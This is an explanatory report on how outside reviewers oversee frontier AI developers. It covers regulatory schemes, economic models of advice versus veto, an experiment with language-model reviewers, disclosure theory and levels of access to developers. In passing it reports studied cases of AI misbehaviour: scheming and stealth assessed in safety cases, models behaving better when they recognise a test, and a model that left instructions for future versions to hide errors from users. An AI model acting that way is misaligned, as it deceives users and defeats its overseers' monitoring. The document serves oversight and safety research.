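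Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees another weakness, which is that a company can say it has shut down the offending model and switched to another. He thinks regulators should clarify which safeguards they could require instead, such as limits on a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office already has the powers it needs but lacks the money, expertise and political backing to use them quickly. Both may be right, since better staffing would not settle whether the rules apply before release.

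### Government testers in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, test advanced models, often before release, but rely on developers to cooperate. If either body finds a problem, it can warn the developer and its own government, but it cannot forbid the release. The developer decides what to do next and does not have to respond publicly.

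Voluntary cooperation can still give a tester early access to a model. When Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in spring 2026, the UK institute was able to test it because Anthropic cooperated. The Commission still had no access after four or five meetings with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, and it could not yet use its enforcement powers. But a developer can also stop cooperating, perhaps after an unwelcome test result.

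In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would make it compulsory for developers to submit frontier models to CAISI before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) examines the proposal closely and points out that CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without a result.

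Suppose the deadline were 30 days and a thorough test took 45. CAISI could either run a shallower test or allow the model's release before testing was complete. Neither choice would hurt the developer, so it would gain little by helping CAISI finish on time. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity, and that the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

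Even if a test finished on time, the developer would still decide whether to release the model. A bad result might change that decision, because OpenAI also proposed that developers be liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption. A company that released a model after a clear government warning could have a weak defense in court. But the deterrent would depend on the legal standard, and Khan notes that the proposal sets out liability as a single principle and leaves that standard for others to write.

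The proposal would also require a yearly audit by an independent third party, who would check, among other things, whether the developer had implemented its own safety framework. Khan objects that such an audit does not test whether the company's public reports are complete or whether its redactions are justified. She suggests that developers file unredacted copies of the reports with a regulator, who could then check both.

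Anthropic published a rival plan eight days later. It would let the government block a model that failed its tests, or reverse a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. Amodei's November proposal would go further.

### American laws on audits and verification

American legislators have taken a particular interest in independent verification organizations (IVOs), which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the laws and bills on IVOs.

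California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets an organization apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as an independent verification organization (IVO). The applicant must show that it has expertise, independence and documented methods for evaluating AI. Would-be IVOs must obtain the designation by 2028, but nobody has to hire one, so a developer that expects a bad result can skip the review. The designation might still matter if customers or insurers start asking for it. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The register will show who offers audits, but the law does not require any company to buy one.

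Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, sets up a pilot in which the state can choose up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against risk standards it sets. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study whether IVOs would be feasible and useful. An Ohio bill from December 2025 would create a voluntary license.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. From 2028, large frontier developers must have independent, qualified professionals audit them every year, with a focus on the developers' assessments of catastrophic risk. These developers will then no longer be able to avoid review altogether. But a developer may release several models in a year, so an annual audit cannot inform every release decision. Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the law mentions no power for the auditor to delay a model and no duty for the developer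 to respond to the findings.

The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require an assessment every six months of whether large frontier developers are reducing catastrophic risks. IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce would do the assessments. Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as a proposal after the companies' September pledges on embedded assessors, so it does not bind anyone yet. A separate discussion draft, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would have CAISI license most IVOs.

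A federal law could also weaken the state ones. OpenAI's proposal would replace state laws on the same frontier risks with federal rules. Khan warns that if Congress cancelled the state laws before CAISI had working tests and there were enough qualified auditors, developers could face less outside review for several years than they do now.

Kalkar and colleagues criticize the existing measures for concentrating on frontier companies and catastrophic risks. They argue that the need for verification depends on how someone uses a model. For example, an employer may need an independent check to screen job applicants with a model but not to draft emails with it. They would also limit each finding to a particular version and use, so that a new version would need a new review and a developer could not present one favorable review as approval of a whole product line.

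The table compares who reviews and who decides under each scheme. For the American laws and bills it follows Kalkar and colleagues' summaries.

| Scheme | Reviewer | Decision-maker | What triggers review | Reply owed to the reviewer | If the advice is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Scientific panel, then the AI Office | European Commission | The panel's suspicion or the AI Office's own decision | No reasons required for closing an alert | The model stays available |
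| UK institute and CAISI | The institute | Developer | The developer's cooperation | None | The release can go ahead |
| OpenAI's June proposal | CAISI | Developer | A planned frontier release | None described | The release can go ahead, with possible liability later |
| California SB 813 | Designated IVO | Whoever commissions the review | A voluntary request | None described | None described |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Up to five IVOs | Not specified | The state's pilot program | None described | None described |
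| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor | Developer | Each year from 2028 | None described | None described |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Licensed IVO | Not specified | Every six months | None described | None described |

Few laws tie a decision to a result, partly because nobody has agreed on what counts as failing. Khan notes that there are no accepted ways to measure loss of control or AI systems' ability to improve themselves, two of the main risks that OpenAI's proposal covers. OpenAI would have CAISI develop the methods with the companies it tests. Kalkar and colleagues, who want lawmakers rather than IVOs to decide which risks justify intervention, also find that state and federal authorities have yet to agree on common criteria for IVOs. The EU leaves the judgment to the Commission, which can therefore act without waiting for an agreed test, but neither the panel nor a developer can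 know in advance which finding would lead to a withdrawal.

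## Should the reviewer only advise, or be able to block?

A decision-maker who thinks a reviewer is too cautious will discount its warnings, even when the reviewer knows more. A reviewer with the power to block can't be ignored in this way, but it can also block good decisions by mistake. Whether advice or blocking power works better depends mostly on how much the reviewer knows and how far its aims differ from the decision-maker's. Several arrangements fall between the two.

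### Advice that nobody can check

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an adviser who knows something the decision-maker doesn't and who wants a slightly different decision. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker can't check it. Economists call this "cheap talk". Sobel and Crawford showed that in equilibrium the adviser can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the proof but confirmed the theorem that equilibria of this kind exist.

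Suppose a reviewer has examined a new AI model and must advise how tightly to restrict it, on a scale from 0 (unrestricted release) to 1 (no release). The best level for the decision-maker is equally likely to be anywhere on this scale, and only the reviewer knows what it is. The reviewer is more cautious and always wants a level 0.1 higher. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the level it wants and the level it gets, so one large error is worse than several small ones that add up to the same size.

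The reviewer can't just report the right level. If the decision-maker believed every report, a reviewer that found that the right level was 0.5 would say 0.6. The decision-maker would learn to subtract 0.1, the reviewer would then say 0.7, and soon the decision-maker would learn nothing from the reports.

A vaguer report can work. Let the reviewer say only whether the right level is below or above some cut-off, c. After "below", the decision-maker's best choice is the middle of the lower range, c/2. After "above", it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. The reviewer will be honest only if it is indifferent between these two answers when the right level is exactly c. At that point it wants c + 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between them:

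c + 0.1 = (1 + 2c)/4

This gives c = 0.3. The decision-maker sets a restriction of 0.15 if the reviewer reports "below 0.3" and 0.65 if it reports "above 0.3". A reviewer that finds exactly 0.3 wants a restriction of 0.4, which is equally far (0.25) from both. It prefers 0.15 if it finds anything lower and 0.65 if it finds anything higher, so it has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Wolitzky, 2024), derives the same condition for any number of messages.

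The ranges are unequal because the decision-maker knows which way the reviewer leans. When a cautious reviewer says that light restrictions are enough, its advice is precise and believable. But the advice "above 0.3" covers 70% of cases, and the reviewer can't credibly single out the worst of them, so the decision-maker chooses 0.65 even when the right level is 0.95. The most dangerous models may therefore end up under-restricted because the reviewer is known for caution.

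More messages would help, but only if the reviewer and the decision-maker agree more closely. By the condition in *Cheap Talk*, Dean's (2017) notes for a course at Columbia, two messages are credible only if the reviewer's bias is below 0.25, and three only if it is below 1/12 (about 0.083). At 0.25 or above, the advice carries no information. Even with a smaller bias, the two sides can get stuck with the decision-maker ignoring the advice and the reviewer, expecting this, putting nothing useful into it.

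| Arrangement, with a bias of 0.1 | Decision-maker's expected loss |
|---|---|
| No advice (always choose 0.5) | 0.083 |
| Advice with two messages | 0.031 |
| The reviewer decides | 0.010 |
| The decision-maker learns the truth | 0 |

The first two figures measure the uncertainty that remains. When the right level could be anywhere in a range of width w, choosing the middle leaves an expected loss of w²/12. With advice, the width is 0.3 in 30% of cases and 0.7 in the rest, which averages out at 0.031. A reviewer that decides for itself is always off by 0.1, and 0.1 squared is 0.010. (This lets the reviewer go slightly above 1 when the right level is near the top. A hard ceiling would make its decisions a little better.)

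The reviewer is also worse off when the decision-maker has reason to doubt its advice. Its expected loss is 0.041 when it advises, but would be 0.010 if the decision-maker knew the truth. The reviewer would therefore prefer to be unable to exaggerate, and one way to achieve this is to provide evidence that the decision-maker can check.

Another way to get credible advice is to ask the reviewer for a comparison. If a reviewer wants more safeguards whatever it finds, its advice on whether a model needs more isn't useful. Wolitzky describes a seller who has two goods and wants to sell one, but doesn't care which. If the seller says which is better, the buyer can believe it, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a reviewer might credibly tell a developer which of two dangers to spend a limited safety budget on. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because the seller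 may slightly prefer to sell one of the goods.

### Letting the reviewer decide

In the example, the decision-maker does better by handing the decision to the reviewer than by listening to advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds that this holds more generally, as long as the conflict between the two sides is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. With a bias of b and two credible messages, the decision-maker's expected loss is b² + 1/48 under advice and b² after handing over the decision. Handing over remains worthwhile even at some levels of bias where advice is useless. Once the bias passes about 0.29, the decision-maker does better by ignoring the reviewer and choosing 0.5.

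Dessein also finds cases in which the decision-maker should hand the decision to an intermediary. If a reviewer has a bias of 0.25, its advice is worthless to the decision-maker, and letting the reviewer decide gives the decision-maker an expected loss of 0.063. The expected loss falls to 0.053 if the decision goes to a board committee that wants only 0.1 more than the decision-maker. The reviewer's views are closer to the committee's than to the decision-maker's, so it can credibly tell the committee whether the right level is below or above 0.2. This is an argument for having outside reviewers report to a fairly cautious committee instead of to the chief executive.

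These gains depend on the decision-maker keeping its word. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, point out that Dessein assumes the decision-maker can commit not to intervene, but that senior managers sometimes do. If a company can rewrite its own safety policy, a veto granted in that policy may work more like advice. OpenAI's agreement with California makes its committee's power harder to take back.

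Dessein finds that keeping a right to overrule usually leaves the decision-maker worse off than handing over the decision entirely, unless the conflict between the two sides is extreme. A likely reason is that the informed side starts proposing whatever will get past the other, so the decision-maker learns less from its proposals. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, however, finds that a veto is better than handing over the decision if it deters the informed side from bad projects it would otherwise carry out, and such projects are likely enough. Under those conditions, the veto is better however far apart the two sides are.

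The deterrence argument probably fits AI better, because the developer usually knows the most and also proposes the release. A reviewer with a veto could then be useful without ever blocking anything, since a developer that expects a refusal may fix the model first or not ask. So nobody can judge such a reviewer by counting its refusals.

### Who really decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over the outcome (real authority). In their model, a decision-maker chooses for itself if it knows enough, and otherwise follows an informed adviser because choosing blindly is too risky.

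Suppose the decision-maker knows enough to decide in 20% of cases and the reviewer, independently, in 60%. The decision-maker settles that 20%, and the reviewer's advice settles 60% of the remaining 80%, or 48% of all cases. In the other 32%, neither knows enough and nothing changes. So a reviewer that can only advise may settle more than twice as many cases as the person with the right to decide.

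That might describe a part-time board with a well-staffed reviewer, but it doesn't describe an executive who can call on the developer's whole staff. If the executive knows enough 90% of the time, the same reviewer settles only 6% of cases.

If that reviewer has the formal right to decide, it gains a lot of control and settles 60% of cases itself. In the other 40%, it has to rely on what the developer tells it. The developer then settles 36% of all cases, because the reviewer approves whatever the developer recommends.

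Aghion and Tirole also argued that authority affects how much effort people put into gathering information. An adviser who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. The power to block might therefore make a reviewer better informed, provided the developer lets it see the evidence.

### When the developer knows more than both

Crawford and Sobel assume that the adviser knows the truth, but a reviewer of an AI model gets much of its evidence from the developer, which usually wants fewer restrictions. The reviewer itself prefers more restrictions, so its advice to the decision-maker reflects both preferences.

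This weakens the case for letting the reviewer decide. A reviewer that had learned nothing would choose 0.6 every time, at an expected loss of 0.093. The decision-maker would do better by choosing 0.5 without the reviewer. In this example, the reviewer has to find the truth in at least 12% of cases before letting it decide is better than ignoring it. That threshold applies when the decision-maker knows nothing. An executive at the developer knows a good deal, so the reviewer would have to find out much more.

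The model also makes the doubtful assumptions that both sides know exactly how cautious the reviewer is and that they make only one decision, on a single scale. In reality, a developer may misjudge a new reviewer, and a reviewer that gives advice every few months can build a reputation for accuracy. The squared loss also penalizes too much restriction and too little equally, although a delayed product and a cyberattack are very different errors.

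Perhaps most importantly, the calculation measures losses from the decision-maker's point of view. If the decision-maker is a company, the restriction it prefers may not account for harm to people who never dealt with it. The public may want the extra 0.1 of restriction that the reviewer prefers. In that case, the public's loss is 0.041 if the reviewer only advises and zero if the reviewer decides. We can't use the theory to settle whether the reviewer should have a veto without first deciding whose interests count.

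### The case for a veto

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that warning an AI company does not control it. The paper proposes a supervisor inside each leading developer, with an employee's access, outside funding and the power to stop any action on a short, published list. Examples include starting a training run above a computing-power threshold, releasing a model above a capability threshold, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive.

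Supporters of a power to block draw their main evidence from banking. A bank supervisor can ask a question, issue a warning, give an order, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. Supervisors rarely need the strongest measures, because a bank that ignores a warning expects an order to follow. Reviewers at AI companies cannot give orders, so a developer that ignores them risks only bad publicity.

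Credit Suisse shows the limits of this argument. The Swiss supervisor had broad powers, used many of them and raised concerns about the bank for years. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They conclude that supervisors must also use the powers they have. But the reasons to hesitate would probably be stronger at an AI company, because a mistaken stop could cost a fortune and the evidence of danger may be thin.

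A veto makes most sense when a mistake is irreversible and mainly hurts outsiders. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case, because nobody can recall the copies.

### The case against a veto

A safety reviewer has a narrow job. It may know how a model could help an attacker, but not how many companies would use the same model to repair their software, or whether a rival is about to release something similar with weaker safeguards. An executive or a public authority has to weigh all of these, while a reviewer with a veto can block a decision without considering most of them.

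A reviewer that can block may also be too cautious, because everyone can see the mistake when it approves a model that then causes harm, but nobody can prove that a blocked model was harmless. The people who would have benefited from the blocked model don't know what they missed. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a low threshold for stopping disrupts safe work, and they mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients.

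A veto can blur responsibility too. When a reviewer can only advise, the executive is responsible for the decision. When the reviewer can also block a release and one goes wrong, the executive can blame the reviewer for allowing it, and the reviewer can blame the executive for wanting it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the company record a named decision owner and any warning before each decision, and that the supervisor record its decisions not to act. These records would help an investigation, though two named people can still blame each other.

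A developer also has a stronger motive to capture a reviewer that can stop its products than one it can ignore. It might try to influence who gets the job, or negotiate a list of triggers so narrow that the veto never applies.

A veto at one company leaves its competitors free to continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that the stops on training and release take effect only after a set number of developers have signed up, as some treaties do. That removes the disadvantage of signing up first, but it also lets one or two reluctant companies hold up the whole arrangement.

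The objections about remit and caution apply mainly to a broad veto. A reviewer could instead have the power to block a decision only when it can show that the developer has broken a specific condition.

### An experiment with broad and narrow powers

*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, September 2026) reports an experiment that compared the power to advise with the power to block, using language models as the reviewers. Two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, each reviewed a proposed choice among seven options. The choice had to respect a fixed limit and, within that limit, do the most good overall.

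In 96 tasks, the options were policies, and the limit protected one of seven imaginary constituents from a policy too far from what that constituent wanted. In another 96, the options were packages of public projects, with limits such as a maximum cost. For every task, Ali gave the reviewers three kinds of proposal: the best choice, one that broke a limit, and one that respected the limits but did less good than another option.

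Under the broad rule, any readable recommendation from the reviewer replaced the proposal. Under the narrow rule, which Ali calls an evidence gate, the recommendation replaced the proposal only if the reviewer correctly showed that the proposal broke a limit and the recommendation didn't. A program checked the figures. Ali applied both rules to the same reviews, so any difference in the outcome came from the rule.

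Under the broad rule, each model replaced 85 of the 96 correct policy proposals with worse ones. The narrow rule necessarily left all 96 unchanged, because a correct proposal breaks no limit. The table shows the difference in how often the final choice was the best one under the narrow rule compared with the broad rule, in percentage points.

| Tasks | Reviewer | Proposal was correct | Proposal broke a limit | Proposal was acceptable but not the best |
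|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Qwen | +88.5 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Policies | Mistral | +88.5 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Projects | Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Projects | Mistral | +40.6 | 0 | −87.5 |

The narrow rule did little harm on the policy tasks, because the reviewers rarely found the best policy anyway. On the project tasks, they could often improve an acceptable proposal, but the narrow rule prevented them from doing so. The better rule therefore depends on how good the original proposals are. With Qwen as reviewer, the narrow rule did better only if more than 46% of the project proposals that broke no limit were already the best choice. With Mistral, the threshold was 68%.

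Ali also checked whether the original form had led the reviewers to make changes. On 48 of the policy tasks, a new form let both reviewers keep the proposal, replace it or escalate the case. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals but fixed only 27 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral fixed 47 of those but spoiled every correct proposal. Neither reviewer escalated any cases.

Finally, Ali had the models write their own policy proposals before reviewing them. Qwen found the best policy in 8 of 96 tasks and Mistral in 4. Most of the other proposals respected the limit, but nearly all of those were the policies that suited the protected constituent best and left everyone else worse off. The narrow rule improved Qwen's final results by about 6 points, while the difference for Mistral was too small to distinguish from chance.

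The reasoning applies to people too, so before giving a reviewer a broad power, it is worth asking how often the developer is already right and how often the reviewer would make things worse. The numbers don't carry over, because the experiment used small models choosing from tables. The models had no income or reputation at stake, so the experiment didn't test how a reviewer behaves under commercial pressure. They also substituted their own choices, whereas a human reviewer with a veto usually just stops something.

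The narrow rule also needed limits that a program could check. A program could come close to checking some conditions for releasing an AI model, such as whether the developer ran a promised test or left a safeguard switched on, but not whether the model would deceive its developer. A narrow veto could cover the checkable conditions and leave the rest to advice, but it would then not cover some of the worst risks. Ali also warns that such a rule will reliably enforce a limit even if it is badly chosen.

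### Between advice and a veto

Several middle forms give a reviewer more influence than advice does without giving it the final say.

| Form | What the decision-maker must do to go ahead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publication alone | Nothing | Depends on outsiders reacting |
| Comply or explain | Publish its reasons | Poor reasons may be enough |
| Delay | Wait | The developer can sit it out |
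| Supermajority to override | Win extra votes | Directors may vote as a bloc |
| Veto | Satisfy the reviewer | The reviewer's mistakes are binding |

If the reviewer can delay a decision but not block it, a mistaken objection loses a few weeks at most. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a version of this power, a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast appeal for the developer. A delay is useful if it brings new evidence, but the decision-maker will learn nothing new if the reviewer gets no further access during that time.

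Limiting the number of delays could also make warnings more believable. Dean notes that having to give something up to send a signal can keep people honest. A reviewer with only two delays a year would have fewer left each time it used one, so it would probably save them for the worst cases. It could then single out an extreme danger, which the reviewer in the cheap-talk example could not do. The risk is that a developer holds back its most contentious release until the reviewer has used both.

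Under a supermajority rule, the reviewer's objection stands unless, say, six of nine directors vote to override it, instead of the five needed for a simple majority. The extra vote matters only if directors judge independently. At OpenAI, where nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the corporation's board, a management that can persuade five might easily persuade six.

Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts. It also makes broader recommendations under a form of comply or explain, in which Meta must respond publicly but need not adopt them. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the Board has issued more than 200 rulings and more than 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos are both Board members, and the 75% figure is the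 Board's own. It counts partial adoption as success, and the Board may avoid recommending things Meta would never accept. Still, the figure suggests that a company will often act on advice it could legally ignore.

Yoshino and Lemos recommend the same combination to AI companies, with a public reply to both kinds of decision. But Meta gave up control over small decisions that it can easily reverse and kept control over its general policies. An AI company that followed this example might let outsiders rule on individual customers' accounts while its executives still decided on every release.

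A reviewer that can only publish its findings has the least power but is the easiest to set up. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent body of five to seven members that would ask AI companies who, inside or outside the company, can stop a dangerous system. To answer properly, a company would have to name a person, give a date and a number that others can measure, and either describe a stop that someone has used or tested or admit that nobody has. The body would publish its judgment of each answer alongside the company's reply, and update its findings every six months. No contributor could supply more than 20% of its funding. The body would close if no developer or investment fund took part within two years.

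The proposed body is modeled on Sweden's Lagrådet, a council of senior judges who say publicly whether a proposed law is sound before parliament votes on it. They can't stop the law, but a government that ignores them does so openly. The proposed body would have less information than the judges, who can read the whole bill. It would not inspect models or certify that they are safe, and a company could meet the standard by admitting that nobody had ever tested its power to stop. Three of the proposal's four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

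## How can a reviewer find out what the developer knows?

A reviewer learns what a developer knows by getting evidence it can check, and sometimes by noticing what the developer won't hand over. The reviewer learns little from a refusal unless it knows the evidence exists, so access matters even if the developer never lies. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors study some of its unreleased models and training records, and let some of the assessors talk to its researchers, but none could read the company's internal messages.

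### When silence gives a developer away

If nobody can check an adviser's claims, the adviser has to be vague to be believed. A developer with a test result can be precise and still be believed, because it can show the records of the test. The developer can hide the result but can't easily fake it. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that hiding it may not work either.

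Suppose each developer scores its model's safety from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (very safe), and every score is equally likely. The safer the decision-maker believes a model to be, the more freely its developer may use it. If all developers kept quiet, the decision-maker would assume the average score, 0.5, so every developer with a better score would publish. The average among those still silent would then be 0.25, so developers with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too. That would lower the average to 0.125, and so on until the decision-maker assumed that any silent developer had a score of 0.

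A decision-maker that assumes the worst about any missing score learns the truth without forcing anyone to publish. This works only if it knows that the developer has a score, and someone who reads a risk report usually doesn't know every test the developer ran.

### When there may be nothing to disclose

In 1985 the accounting researcher Ronald Dye worked out what happens when outsiders can't tell whether a silent company is hiding bad news or has no news.

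Say that a share p of developers have a score, while the rest never ran the test and can't prove it. Developers with scores below some cut-off, t, stay silent and pass for developers that never ran the test. A developer that scores exactly t does equally well either way, so t must equal the average among all silent developers. Some of these have no score, and their models average 0.5. The others are hiding a score below t, and their models average t/2. This gives:

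t = [0.5(1 − p) + (t/2)pt] / [(1 − p) + pt]

The solution is:

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Developers that have a score | Score below which they stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | None |

If half of developers have a score, a developer whose model scored 0.05 can withhold the result, and the decision-maker will treat the model as if it had scored 0.41. More testing reduces the problem, but the results that stay hidden are always the worst ones. Developers that never ran the test are also worse off, because the decision-maker rates their models at 0.41 instead of 0.5.

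A reviewer can fix much of this by certifying a list of the tests the developer ran, without revealing any scores. The decision-maker then knows which results exist and can again assume the worst about any that are missing. The list also exposes selective reporting. A developer that runs five independent tests of this kind and publishes only the best result will report 0.83 on average, although the average result is 0.5.

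According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, and told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. This made METR less certain of the result, but Anthropic's staff did a basic check of those tasks, which removed much of the doubt.

A drawback of certification is that a developer that must reveal whatever it finds may prefer not to look. In the example, a developer that provably has no score gets the average treatment, 0.5. Running the test and publishing the result would get it the same treatment on average, so it will skip the test if running it costs anything. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which tests are compulsory and treat a missing one as a failure.

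### Six levels of access

Publishing more information can't give outsiders everything they need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited time to continuous checks that would hold up even against deception. The level a reviewer can reach depends largely on what the developer lets it see.

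| Access to | What a reviewer can find out | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the published argument makes sense | Whether the developer did what it describes |
| Unredacted reports | Whether the redactions hide anything important | Evidence the developer never put in the report |
| Models | How the model behaves in the reviewer's own tests | Behavior that appears only in training or daily use |
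| Training records | What the developer rewarded and how the model responded | Why staff made the choices they did |
| Staff | Doubts, blind spots and where to look next | What people won't tell an outsider |
| Internal messages | What staff told each other at the time | Anything nobody wrote down |

Developers don't have to grant these in order. A reviewer might interview staff, for instance, without ever running a model.

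### A review from public documents

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its Gemini 2.5 Pro model internally. The company argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders from SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London examined that argument. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, for a total of roughly four months of work for one person. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise relied on public information.

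In its safety case, Google DeepMind claimed that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and where it is running. The company then used tests on simpler stand-in tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then applied Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method that splits a case into claims, arguments and evidence and looks for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn the conclusion. Two reviewers each checked every step of one half of the argument, then criticized each other's work. The team also made its own list of ways the model could cause harm and developed three arguments for the opposite conclusion. Two members tried to measure how strongly the test results supported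 the claims. They found the exercise instructive but could not use the output directly.

The reviewers' most important objection was that a model may not need exceptional stealth to do severe damage. They pointed to two accidents in which a single change got past ordinary controls without anyone having to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

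The CrowdStrike outage is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was too small to count as severe harm. The reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. Neither accident shows that a saboteur would escape notice, but the CrowdStrike outage is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind had labeled its evidence for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither, only a short comparison with how companies supervise human employees.

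They could not judge several other things at all:

- whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to deploy the model, or had written it only as research;
- how much damage counted as "severe harm", which is why the reviewers had to supply a definition;
- whether the case covered the model alone or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it;
- whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees;
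- how long the conclusion would stay valid, given that developers want models to have situational awareness because it makes them more useful.

The reviewers also did not know whether Google DeepMind had skipped the hazard analysis that usually comes before a safety case in other industries, or had done it and kept it private. This is Dye's problem in practice, and reading public documents more carefully can't solve it. The review showed that the published argument was weaker than it looked, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

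### What questions, models and records add

A reviewer that can question the developer learns things that no document contains. For the review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and a draft of an internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. Some answers led METR to drop an objection or treat it as less serious.

Anthropic had tested how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and the model had done better than its predecessors. In one answer, Anthropic told METR that the experiments' method had problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide its actions, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

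Access to the model lets a reviewer run its own tests. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models. They also let METR read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers.

But tests on a finished model miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that final testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

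Training records can fill some of these gaps. For example, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found its GPT-5.6 Sol model had started, during training, to leave instructions for future versions to hide errors from users. OpenAI published that finding itself, but an outsider who tested only the finished model might never have seen it.

A reviewer needs to talk to the people who made the records as well as read them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots." Internal messages matter most when a reviewer is trying to establish what a company knew and when. For example, a reviewer who wanted to know why OpenAI's staff saw no need in June to stop the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face would probably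 start with the messages.

### What OpenAI agreed to show its assessors

OpenAI tried out deeper access from July 21 to August 11, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to work at the company. CNA reports that the two could study internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and described them in a 61-page report for the company. The public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive details from it, and the researchers were not allowed to disclose the redactions.

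The company announced a larger program on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organizations take part.

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports, with redactions |
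| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not specified | Versions of the model saved during the run, and records of training, testing and monitoring | Findings, with redactions |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | A report with redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |
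| Goodfire | How models work internally during training | Not specified | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

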